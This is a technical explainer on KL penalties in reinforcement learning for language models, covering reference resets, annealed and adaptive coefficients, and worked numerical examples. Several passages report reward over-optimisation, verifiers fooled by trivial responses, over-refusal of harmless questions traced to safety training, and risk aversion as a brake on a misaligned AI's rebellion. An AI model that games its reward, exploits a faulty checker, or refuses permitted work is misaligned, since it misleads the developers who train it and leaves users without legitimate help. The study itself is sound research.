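# Adaptive, annealed and removed KL penalties in reinforcement learning for language models

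## What does the KL penalty hold a language model to?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a numerical reward, and the training algorithm shifts the model's probabilities toward the responses that scored well. A KL penalty is an extra term in the training objective that discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy made before the reinforcement learning began. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

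Since 2017, developers have variously adjusted the penalty's strength during training to hit a chosen divergence, fixed it at a small value, lowered ("annealed") it as the run proceeds, or removed it. Others have kept the penalty but replaced the reference copy with a newer one partway through. These choices affect how far a model can end up from where it started. They may also affect how much of its original caution survives, such as refusing harmful requests or admitting that it doesn't know, but this is uncertain because KL measures changes in probability without distinguishing which behaviour changed.

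*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used a KL penalty in training small networks to compose melodies and propose drug-like molecules. Each network had already learned from data to predict the next note or symbol, and was then trained further with rewards for obeying music theory or for useful chemical properties. Networks trained on data alone produced melodies that wandered, but hand-written rewards are incomplete, so the researchers kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and penalised the new one for diverging from it. This approach came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) then applied the same penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with rewards learned from human judgements.

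### The objective

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy and write it π, so that π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. With r(x, y) for the reward and π_ref for the reference model, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π || π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over the training prompts and the policy's own responses. In the second term, the coefficient β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given amount of divergence. Later work multiplies the KL by β, while Jaques and colleagues divided the reward by a constant c. Multiplying their objective by c gives the same trade-off.

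Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on a few tied ones, even if the reward were perfect. With the penalty, the best policy is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the total rescaled to one. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for more practical reasons. They wanted to keep the policy in the region where their learned reward was still valid, and in their style tasks, where people judged only the style of a continuation, they relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

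### KL for a choice between two options

For a single prompt, the divergence is

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where the sum runs over all responses, and training averages the result over prompts. In words, draw responses from the policy, ask how much likelier each one is under the policy than under the reference, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

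Suppose a prompt offers $40 for certain or a coin flip for $100, and the model can give only two answers. The reference model takes the sure money 90 percent of the time. Training has brought the policy down to 60 percent. Then

KL = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31 nats

Now let the reward be 1 for gambling and 0 for the sure money. The shift raises expected reward from 0.1 to 0.4. If β is 0.1, the penalty takes back only 0.03, and the move is well worth making. If β is 1, the penalty takes back 0.31, which leaves 0.09, slightly less than the 0.1 that the policy would have scored by staying put. (A smaller shift would still pay.)

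The order of the two models matters, and swapping them in this example gives 0.23 nats. The usual penalty, known as reverse KL, averages over the policy's own responses. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* says that it penalizes the policy for putting probability where the reference would not.

### Tokens, sequences, and where the penalty enters

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. A policy that diverges by an average of 0.01 nats per token diverges by 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens. A KL value therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or for the whole response.

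Implementations also differ in where they put the penalty. The older recipe uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm, and subtracts the penalty from the reward. At each token t the algorithm receives

r_t = (reward model's score) − β · ln[ π(token) / π_ref(token) ]

and it treats the charge like any other reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same question and scores each against the group's average. GRPO leaves the reward alone and adds the KL term directly to the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises, which keeps the comparison within the group simple. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same split between the standard recipe and GRPO, while noting that other variants exist.

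Whether the KL penalty is placed in the reward or in the loss changes what the optimiser learns. Suppose the reference model usually answers a harmful request with "Sorry" and occasionally with "Sure", and the policy opens with "Sure" and continues with text that the reference would almost never write. If the penalty is in the reward, the penalties on the later tokens also discourage opening with "Sure". With the penalty in the loss, the optimiser corrects each position separately, so it ignores the opening token's effect on later penalties. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the effect that the loss version omits.

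*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that the exact gradient of the sequence-level KL has two parts, and that placing the penalty in the reward computes one part while placing it in the loss computes the other. When the trainer estimates KL by the plain log-ratio, the part that the reward placement omits averages to zero, so omitting it does not bias the gradient. GRPO places the penalty in the loss and uses a different estimator, and the part it omits does not average to zero. Two runs with the same β and reference model can therefore apply different penalties.

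### Two anchors that people confuse

PPO and GRPO also restrain the policy with a second mechanism that is easy to mistake for the KL penalty. Both algorithms generate a batch of responses and can then take several gradient steps on it. The version of the model that generated the batch is called the sampling policy, or often the "old" policy in papers. After a few steps, the current policy differs from the sampling policy, so the batch no longer represents what the current policy would generate.

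*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with clipping. The method takes the ratio of an action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampling policy, and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, with ε typically 0.2. If a token had probability 0.10 when the model generated the batch and it led to a good result, the objective stops improving once its probability reaches 0.12. The probability can still overshoot, because clipping only removes the incentive to go further and doesn't impose a hard limit.

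Then the algorithm generates a new batch, and clipping now measures change from 0.12. Twelve rounds of 20 percent growth take that token's probability from 0.10 to about 0.89. So clipping limits how far the policy moves in each update, but not how far it moves in total. The KL penalty measures change from the reference model, which stays fixed while the sampling policy changes during training.

| Model | When it changes | What trainers measure from it |
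|---|---|---|
| Policy | at every gradient step | nothing; it is the model in training |
| Sampling policy | with every new batch | the clipping ratio |
| Reference model | never, or only at a reference reset | the KL penalty |
| Starting model | never | total movement over the run |

Some of the confusion arises because papers measure KL from different policies. The PPO paper proposes a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping, but measures it from the sampling policy, so the penalty limits the size of each step. Ψ-learning, an older algorithm that Jaques and colleagues adapted, likewise used the previous iteration's policy as its prior, which they replaced with the fixed pretrained network. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also measures KL from the sampling policy in its GRPO runs, because its controlled experiments train from scratch and have no separate reference model. It uses the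 familiar coefficient of 0.04, so a reader who saw only "GRPO, β = 0.04" would reasonably assume that the penalty was measured from a reference model.

### Local and cumulative drift

As long as the reference model is the starting model, one number describes how far the policy has gone. But in the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the algorithm copies the current policy into the reference slot at the start of each outer round. This is a reference reset, and the training between two resets is a segment. From the first reset onward there are two quantities to track:

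local drift = KL(policy || current reference model)

cumulative drift = KL(policy || starting model)

The penalty acts only on local drift. A reset returns local drift to zero but does not change the policy or its cumulative drift.

The earlier example shows how local and cumulative drift can differ. The starting model took the sure $40 in 90 percent of cases, and the first segment brought this down to 60 percent, at a local drift of 0.31 nats. If the reference is reset there and a second segment brings the figure down to 20 percent, the local drift is 0.33 nats, about the same as in the first segment. The cumulative drift is 1.36 nats, more than twice the sum of the two local drifts. KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and adding the local drifts does not give the cumulative drift.

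### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four responses, fitted a reward model to the picks, and trained the policy against that model's scores. People may judge by shortcuts, and the reward model may be wrong about text unlike its training samples, which is what a drifting policy produces. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a check of whether the final answer matches the key or the program passes its tests. These checks can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a string-matching checker that can reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and language-model judges that approved a response consisting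 of a single colon. Code can pass every available test and still fail on inputs that the tests omit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) observes that the training objective does not distinguish a correct response from a wrong one that the verifier accepts. The paper adds that regularisation cannot be relied on to separate them, since it draws only on the policy and the verifier.

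### What a cautious starting model is

"Caution" covers three behaviours here, and a starting model can have one without the others.

The most familiar example is refusal, where the model declines to help with something harmful. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) gives "Sorry, I cannot help with that" as a typical refusal.

Abstention concerns questions that the model cannot answer reliably, whether or not they are harmful. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone and who asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. A model that abstains asks for the weight or says that it can't give a dose without it. The paper counts any response that refrains from answering directly as abstention, including a partial answer,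 and distinguishes abstention from refusals on grounds of policy or safety.

Risk aversion is a preference for safer options over gambles with a higher average payoff. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the standard case is a model that takes a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, though the gamble is worth $50 on average. The idea is that a misaligned but risk-averse AI would rather accept modest, reliable payment than attempt a risky rebellion. Risk aversion is a matter of degree, and a model that always picked the certain option would have too much of it. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) aims for an agent that values the same gamble at about $38, so it would accept a sure $39 instead but turn down a sure $37. It would also take a 75 percent chance of $600 over a sure $5. Risk-averse starting models already exist, since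 Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained several open models to choose this way in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*.

### The penalty preserves good and bad habits alike

The formula for KL contains only two sets of probabilities, with no term for harm, uncertainty or risk. If the reference model refuses to explain how to build a weapon, the penalty discourages the policy from explaining it. The penalty also discourages the policy from answering any harmless questions that the reference model refuses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces refusals of harmless questions to safety training itself, in which models come to associate refusal with innocent wording that happened to appear in harmful training examples. Korbak and colleagues list other traits that a pretrained model may have, including offensiveness, social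 bias and dishonesty. The policy can lose any of these under a KL penalty, but the change must raise the reward enough to offset the penalty, which is weighted by the same β as when the policy loses something valuable.

The penalty can therefore preserve caution only if the reference model is cautious. If a developer starts reinforcement learning from a base model, which has had no safety training, and penalises departures from it, the penalty keeps the policy close to a model that may seldom refuse anything. In a run with reference resets, if the policy has lost its caution by the time of a reset, the new reference model lacks it too, and the penalty then discourages the policy from regaining it.

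## How far from its start does each schedule let a model move?

Suppose a starting model, offered $40 for certain or a coin flip for $100, takes the sure money 95 percent of the time and gambles the other 5 percent. The reward is 0.1 higher when it gambles, and β is 0.1. If the optimiser finds the policy that scores best on its objective, the trained model will gamble between 12.5 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the schedule.

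### A fixed coefficient

Let the reference model be the starting model throughout. The expected reward and the KL are both averages over the policy's own responses, so the objective for this prompt fits inside a single average:

J(π) = −β · E[ ln( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ]

The expression underneath π(y) would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, makes it one:

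π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π || π*)

Training can't change the first term. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the unique best policy. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) rearranges the last line to show that any other policy falls short of the best score by β times its KL from π*.

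With only two answers, Z drops out of the odds:

odds of gambling = reference odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The gap and β are both 0.1, so the multiplier is e, about 2.72. The starting odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. They rise to 0.143, a probability of 12.5 percent, at a cumulative drift of 0.043 nats. After that, more training steps won't move the model further.

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, note that at the optimum no response's log-probability can have changed by more than the range of the rewards divided by β. In the example that ratio is 1, so no answer can become more than 2.72 times as likely as it was before training. A weaker limit applies even if training never reaches the optimum. The starting model has no KL penalty, so another policy can match its score only if the gain in reward is at least β times the KL. A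 policy that gambled more than about 22 percent of the time would score worse than the starting model.

The limit depends on the reward and the starting model as well as on β, so knowing that a run used β = 0.1 isn't enough to tell how far the model could move. If gambling earned 1.0 more reward instead of 0.1 more, the same β would multiply the odds of gambling by about 22,000, and the model would gamble 99.9 percent of the time. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calculates the β that would bring a model to 90 percent success on a pass-or-fail reward. It is about 0.23 for a model that starts at 10 percent and about twice that for one that starts at 50 percent.

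### Five segments at the same coefficient

Now keep β at 0.1 but reset the reference model whenever training has converged. After each reset the same formula applies again, starting from the policy that the last segment produced, so each segment multiplies the odds of gambling by another 2.72. Written out for i segments:

π_i ∝ π_(i−1) · exp(r/β) ∝ … ∝ π_0 · exp(i·r/β) = π_0 · exp( r / (β/i) )

where π_0 is the starting model and ∝ means "equal after rescaling to sum to one". The last expression is the optimum for a single run against the starting model with coefficient β/i. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive this in an appendix, and Shu and colleagues prove the same result independently. Five converged segments at 0.1 therefore end where one converged run at 0.02 would.

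| Segment | Gambling rate when it ends | Local drift (nats) | Cumulative drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 28.0% | 0.085 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 51.4% | 0.121 | 0.872 |
| 4 | 74.2% | 0.109 | 1.664 |
| 5 | 88.7% | 0.065 | 2.308 |

The model has gone from seldom gambling to nearly always gambling. The KL term in the training logs would have shown only five small bumps, none above about 0.12 nats, with the last two getting smaller. The bumps sum to 0.42 nats, while the cumulative drift is 2.31.

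More segments would widen the gap between local and cumulative drift. Each segment's local drift is at most the reward gained in that segment divided by β, by the same argument that gave the 22 percent limit. The gains across all segments total at most 0.095, so the local drifts sum to at most 0.95 nats, however many resets there are. With more resets, the model gets closer to gambling every time, where the cumulative drift is −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats.

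*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes training with a fixed reference as a search inside a KL ball around the initial policy. In its account, a reference that follows the policy limits each update but lets the updates accumulate, and the process as a whole aims at the objective with no KL term. In the notation above, β/i goes to zero as i grows.

### Why the local drifts don't add up to the cumulative drift

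The log-ratios of a single response do add up across segments. The first segment raised the probability of gambling from 5 to 12.5 percent, a log-ratio of 0.92. Over all five segments, the log-ratios for gambling add up to ln(0.887/0.05), or 2.88. The log-ratios for the sure money are negative and add up in the same way.

Local and cumulative drift average these log-ratios with different weights. The first segment's local drift weights its log-ratios by how often the policy gave each answer when that segment ended. The policy gambled 12.5 percent of the time at that point, so the large log-ratio for gambling received little weight and the local drift was 0.043 nats. The cumulative drift weights the same log-ratios by the final policy, which gambles 88.7 percent of the time. With those weights, the first segment contributes 0.80 nats, almost nineteen times as much. The later segments contribute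 0.69, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.06 nats, and all five contributions make up the cumulative drift of 2.31 nats. Early segments have small local drift because the model still seldom takes the option whose probability is growing.

An identity in Dymetman's paper leads to an exact expression for the discrepancy between two converged segments:

cumulative drift = first local drift + second local drift + (reward gained in the second segment) / (β in the first)

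In the example, the second segment raises the reward by 0.0155, and dividing by 0.1 gives 0.155 nats. This is the difference between the cumulative drift of 0.283 and the sum of the local drifts, 0.043 and 0.085. The extra term is positive whenever both segments optimize the same reward, but it could be negative if the reward changed between them. For example, if the second segment exactly undid the first, both local drifts would be positive but the cumulative drift would be zero. The sum of the local drifts is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the cumulative drift in general.

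### Lowering the coefficient

If the developer never resets the reference but lowers β from 0.1 to 0.02 over the run, the model reaches the same end point as with the five segments. It gambles 88.7 percent of the time, and its cumulative drift is 2.31 nats. Ackermann and colleagues use such a schedule as a comparison. They keep the original reference and divide β by 2, then 3 and so on, so that each stage has the same optimum as the matching segment with resets.

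The two runs end at the same point, but they differ in what the training log shows and in whether the move can be undone. When the developer only lowers β, the penalty still measures the whole distance from the starting model, so the log shows all 2.31 nats. The move is also reversible in principle, because putting β back to 0.1 returns the optimum to 12.5 percent. After five resets, raising β does not reverse the move. Even a sixth segment with β at 1.0, ten times stronger, would raise the gambling rate from 88.7 to 89.6 percent, because the reward still favours gambling and the penalty now measures distance from the most recently reset model.

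Put generally, without resets only the latest β determines the optimum. With resets, every segment leaves its mark, and the total change in the log-odds is

reward gap × (1/β_1 + 1/β_2 + … + 1/β_i)

The effects of lowering β and resetting the reference compound each other. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 leads to a gambling rate of 28.0 percent without a reset and 51.4 percent with a reset in between.

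### Aiming for a chosen KL

An adaptive controller raises β when the measured KL is above a target and lowers it when the KL is below. If it succeeds, the KL ends at the target and β is whatever that takes. Suppose the target is 0.5 nats from the starting model. The gambling rate p then has to satisfy

p · ln(p/0.05) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/0.95) = 0.5

and the only solution above 5 percent is close to 38 percent. The controller gets there by settling on a β of about 0.041. If gambling paid 1.0 more instead of 0.1, β would settle at about 0.41 and the model would still stop at 38 percent. This is a real advantage over a fixed β, which let the same change in the reward take the model to 99.9 percent.

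The drawback is that the controller also lets the model move the full allowed distance when doing so gains little reward. Suppose gambling earned only 0.01 more reward than not gambling. A fixed β of 0.1 would leave the model at 5.5 percent, but the controller would keep lowering β until the model reached 38 percent again. In effect, the controller moves the model to the target instead of only stopping it from going further, at least as long as some reward pulls the model away from its start.

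In this two-answer example, a model that always gambles is 3.0 nats from the start, so a target above that wouldn't restrain it at all. The target also limits cumulative drift only if the controller measures KL from the starting model. If the reference is reset to the current model after the first 0.5 nats, a second segment with the same target would take the model from gambling 38 percent of the time to about 86 percent.

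### No penalty

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gambles, and the starting model's caution affects only how long training takes to reach that policy.

Let L be the log-odds of gambling, ln(p/(1 − p)), and let the optimiser climb the gradient of expected reward with L as its only parameter, at unit rate. Then

dL/dt = 0.1 · p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the model nearly always gives the same answer, because there is then little contrast between answers to produce a gradient. Converting a change in log-odds to a change in probability multiplies by the same factor again, so p changes at a rate of 0.1 · p²(1 − p)². Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive this squared factor for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*, before accounting for how GRPO rescales rewards. In the example, the gambling rate changes about 28 times faster at 50 percent than at 5 percent.

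The time needed to get from log-odds L_0 to L_1 is

t = 10 · [ F(L_1) − F(L_0) ], where F(L) = 2L + exp(L) − exp(−L)

Going from 5 percent to 50 percent takes about 248 time units, and going from 1 percent to 50 percent takes about 1,082. When the gamble's starting probability p is very small, the time is roughly 10/p, so a gamble that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times longer to reach 50 percent. The starting probability doesn't change where the model ends up unless it is exactly zero, in which case none of these processes can raise it. Language models ordinarily give every response a nonzero probability.

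Because of the slow start, a short run without a penalty can look safer than it is. For the first 141 time units, the unpenalised model gambles less than 12.5 percent of the time, the rate at which it would settle under the fixed penalty. An evaluation at that point would not show that only the run with the fixed penalty will settle there.

GRPO shortens the delay. It divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the gap when only two rewards are possible. A reward difference of 0.1 then has the same effect on the update as a difference of 1.0. Under the equation that Rad and colleagues derive for a perfectly reliable checker, reaching 50 percent takes about 8 units of time from 5 percent and 20 from 1 percent. The lower start takes 2.4 times as long, compared with 4.4 times under plain gradient ascent. These figures are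 averages over many samples. With eight responses in a group and a gambling rate of 5 percent, about two-thirds of the groups contain no gamble, and GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are identical.

The effect of a more cautious start can be compared across the schedules:

| Schedule | Starting at 5% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 0.1 | ends at 12.5% | ends at 2.7% |
| Target of 0.5 nats | ends at 38% | ends at 22% |
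| Five segments at 0.1, or β lowered to 0.02 | ends at 88.7% | ends at 60.0% |
| No penalty, plain gradient ascent | passes 50% at 248 units, tends to 100% | passes 50% at 1,082 units, tends to 100% |

In the first three rows, a model that starts more cautious also ends more cautious. The third row is a partial exception, because further resets would move both models towards 100 percent. With no penalty, extra caution at the start only delays the change.

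### A vanishing penalty and an absent one

As β shrinks through 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the gambling rate approaches its value at β = 0, but this pattern doesn't hold for anything that the reward doesn't distinguish.

Suppose the model initially gambles and mentions the risk in 4 percent of its responses, and gambles without mentioning it in 1 percent. Both kinds of gamble get the same reward, so the optimal policy multiplies their probabilities by the same exp(r/β), and the odds stay at 4 to 1 for every positive β. As β approaches zero, the probability of taking the sure money also approaches zero, and the probabilities of gambling with and without a warning approach 80 and 20 percent. Converged segments with resets preserve these odds for the same reason.

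Dymetman proves the general version for pass-or-fail rewards. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the starting model restricted to passing responses, with their relative odds unchanged. Of all policies that always pass, it has the lowest KL from the starting model. In the example, its KL is 3.0 nats, compared with 3.2 for a policy that always gambles with a warning and 4.6 for one that always gambles without a warning.

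At β = 0, all three policies get the same score, as does every other mixture of the two kinds of gamble, so the optimiser and chance determine which one training reaches. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO without a penalty, when several answers earn the same reward, the one that was most likely at the start eventually gets all the probability. Here that would be the gamble with a warning. If the starting odds had instead been 4 to 1 against a warning, the warnings would have disappeared completely, even though the reward never penalised them.

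In practice, a very small penalty may help little more than no penalty. The filtered model beats the policy that never warns by β times the difference in their KL, or 1.6β. When β is 0.001, the advantage is only 0.0016 in reward, and noise could easily hide it in a run of ordinary length.

### Where real training departs from the formulas

Resets are equivalent to a smaller β if every segment converges, which is a demanding assumption for a cautious model. In the example, plain gradient ascent on the penalised objective needs about 115 time units to cover half of the first segment's change in log-odds. If all five segments stopped halfway, the model would end at 39 percent instead of 88.7 percent. Shu and colleagues treat each unfinished segment as an error relative to the exact step, and their guarantee weakens as these errors accumulate.

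Resetting more often doesn't bring a run closer to the formula either. KL is at its minimum of zero when the policy equals its reference model, so its gradient is also zero there, and the penalty has no effect immediately after a reset. A run that reset the reference after every gradient step would therefore be training without a penalty, whatever the value of β.

Ackermann and colleagues provide some experimental evidence on how well the equivalence holds. They compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 to a run without resets at β = 0.06. At the point where the theory predicts a match, the two runs scored roughly the same on the reward model used in training, but the run with resets scored clearly higher on a second reward model that stood in for people's true preferences. At least one run had therefore not reached the optimum they share, because at that optimum they would have been the same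 policy and matched on every measure.

The formulas also assume that the model can adjust each response's probability independently. A real network produces all its responses from one set of parameters, and it may not be able to represent the policy given by the formula. Dymetman demonstrates this with a toy model that writes three-symbol sequences from a three-symbol alphabet. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, but the model chooses the third symbol based only on the second, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. He optimised the penalised objective at several values of β. At β = 0.2 the model put 97 percent of its probability on three of the nine passing sequences, and at 0.1 it put 97 percent on just one. At even smaller β, the model ended up nearly twice as far from the filtered model as the best policy it could have represented, measured by total variation (another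 measure of the difference between distributions).

This weakens the reassurance that a vanishing penalty offers over having no penalty. At any positive β, an unconstrained model keeps its starting relative odds among equally rewarded answers, but a constrained model may give them up to pass slightly more often, and is more likely to do so as β gets smaller.

The calculation for the $40 question treats it as the only prompt in training. In a real model, prompts share parameters, as responses do, so learning to gamble in that question can change the answers to questions about medicine or investments, including questions that aren't in the training set. The KL penalty averages over the training prompts, so it doesn't directly penalize changes in the answers to other prompts.

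## How do adaptive controllers steer toward a chosen KL?

In the two-option example, the adaptive controller reached its target KL exactly because the calculation could set β to whatever value was needed. A real controller uses a noisy estimate of KL in the latest batch and changes β by a limited amount each time. Its effect on a whole run depends mostly on which model it measures KL from.

### PPO's rule for a single update

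With the adaptive penalty in the PPO paper of 2017, the algorithm measures the KL between the policy before each update and the policy after it, and compares the result with a target:

- If the KL is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves.
- If the KL is more than 1.5 times the target, β doubles.
- In between, β stays the same.

With a target of 0.01 nats, β stays the same as long as the KL is between about 0.0067 and 0.015. An update that moves the policy by 0.02 nats doubles β starting with the next update, but the algorithm doesn't undo the step that was too large. Schulman and colleagues reported that such misses were rare and that β adjusted so quickly that its initial value hardly mattered.

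"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" uses an adaptive rule because it is hard to find one KL coefficient β that suits different problems, or even the whole of one run. The paper's experiments gave the rule only modest support. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the best of three adaptive settings averaged 0.74 and the best of four fixed coefficients averaged 0.72, while clipping, used in place of a KL penalty, averaged 0.82.

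Like clipping, the rule doesn't limit how far the policy moves in total. The robot policies in these tests sampled their actions from a normal distribution. If only the mean of that distribution moves, KL is proportional to the square of the distance it moves. Ten updates in the same direction that each meet a target of 0.01 nats therefore put the policy 1 nat from where it began, and a hundred put it 100 nats away.

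### Measuring from the original model

Ziegler and colleagues also used a target KL, but measured it from the original language model, which stays fixed for the whole run. They used a target because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. If runs end at about the same KL, a difference in quality can't simply come from one model having moved further than another.

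Their controller computes how far the KL is from the target as a fraction of the target, and limits the result to the range from −0.2 to 0.2:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured KL is 9 and β is 0.100. The relative error is 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β is multiplied by 1.02 and becomes 0.102. A KL of 60 nats would give the same result. Since 1.02 to the power of 35 is about 2, doubling β takes about 35 updates even if the KL is far above the target throughout, whereas PPO's rule doubles it in one update.

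The slower pace suits this controller because it measures distance from the original model, which builds up over many updates and takes many more to shrink. If the controller doubled β at every high reading, it could multiply β several times before the KL responded. Under PPO's rule, every measurement starts from zero, so a new β shows its full effect at the next reading. Thirty-five updates were also a small part of the run, since Ziegler and colleagues trained their style models on 2 million responses in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches.

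Software libraries copied the controller with a small change. OpenDILab's *kl controller* replaces the 0.1 with the number of steps since the last adjustment, divided by a "horizon". Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source library TRL, lists a default horizon of 10,000 and a default batch size of 128. If each response counts as a step, the multiplier on the error is 0.0128, and doubling β takes about 270 updates. That is about 35,000 responses, almost the same as in the original.

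### What a KL target does and doesn't guarantee

β stops changing only when the measured KL equals the target. But that KL is an average over prompts. An average of 6 nats is compatible with 5 nats on 990 prompts and 105 nats on ten others, and the controller would treat that batch the same as one with 6 nats on every prompt.

The controller also reacts late, starting at the beginning of the run. The policy is then identical to the original model, so the KL is zero and β falls by 2 percent per update. If the policy needs 100 updates to get within 20 percent of the target, β will have dropped from 0.1 to 0.013 by then. If 0.1 was about the right value for holding the policy at the target, the KL will overshoot, and it has to stay well above the target for about another 100 updates before β returns to 0.1.

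This loosening is intentional. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, which documents another library's version of the controller, explains that a KL below the target lowers the coefficient, "allowing the model to stray further from the reference model". That suits a developer who wants to compare runs at equal KL. A developer who wants only an upper limit, for instance to preserve caution, would need a rule that raises β when KL exceeds the target and never lowers β below some floor.

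The formula does not help with choosing the target. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Their continuations were 24 tokens long, so these targets allowed 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. TRL's default target was also 6 nats, which would allow only 0.012 nats per token for 500-token answers.

Reaching the target KL doesn't determine how the policy has changed, so two policies at the same KL can earn considerably different rewards. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a small model with a known sentiment reward, where they could estimate the best reward available at each KL. After 2 million responses, their policies earned well below that estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap.

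The researchers also had an accident which showed that a KL penalty can keep text natural without keeping it inoffensive. A coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, but training still favoured natural language. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only coherent, sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

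If the developer resets the reference during the run, the target limits only drift from the new reference. The controller begins lowering β again, as it did at the start of the run, so the penalty weakens while the KL from the new reference rises toward the target.

### Early evidence on how strong the penalty should be

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, used a fixed KL coefficient β of 0.02. OpenAI tried a range of values and had people rate the quality of the responses from 1 to 7. Ratings were highest when β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. As with any fixed β, the best value depends on the scale of the reward.

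A second experiment shows more about what a penalty preserves. RLHF had lowered InstructGPT's scores on public tests, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD v2. Using a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the developers measured KL from the pretrained model and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. The scores didn't fully recover, and the reward fell significantly. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked much better. SQuAD v2 partly tests abstention, because it includes questions that the passage doesn't answer and the model should say so. The overall score doesn't separate abstention from ordinary reading, so the result is only indirect evidence about caution. It suggests, though, that a strong penalty on the training prompts can fail to preserve behaviour on other prompts.

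In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues used the adaptive controller to train GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively. PPO with the penalty raised the sentiment score from 0.49 to 0.60. Without the penalty the score reached 0.84, but perplexity, which is higher when a language model gives the text a lower probability, rose from 33.8 to 41.9. On two other tasks, which the pretrained model could barely do, the penalty pushed the policies towards nonsense, and they learned to repeat parts of the input. Measuring KL from a model that had already been fine-tuned on the task with supervised learning reduced the problem.

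The most careful early study asked whether the penalty prevents reward over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps gaining reward-model score while its responses get worse by the standard that the reward model imitates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, smaller "proxy" reward models learned from most of those labels, and PPO trained policies against a proxy. Because the gold model could score any response cheaply, the researchers could follow the true reward throughout training. It rose at first and later fell, and they fitted it with

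gold score = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL

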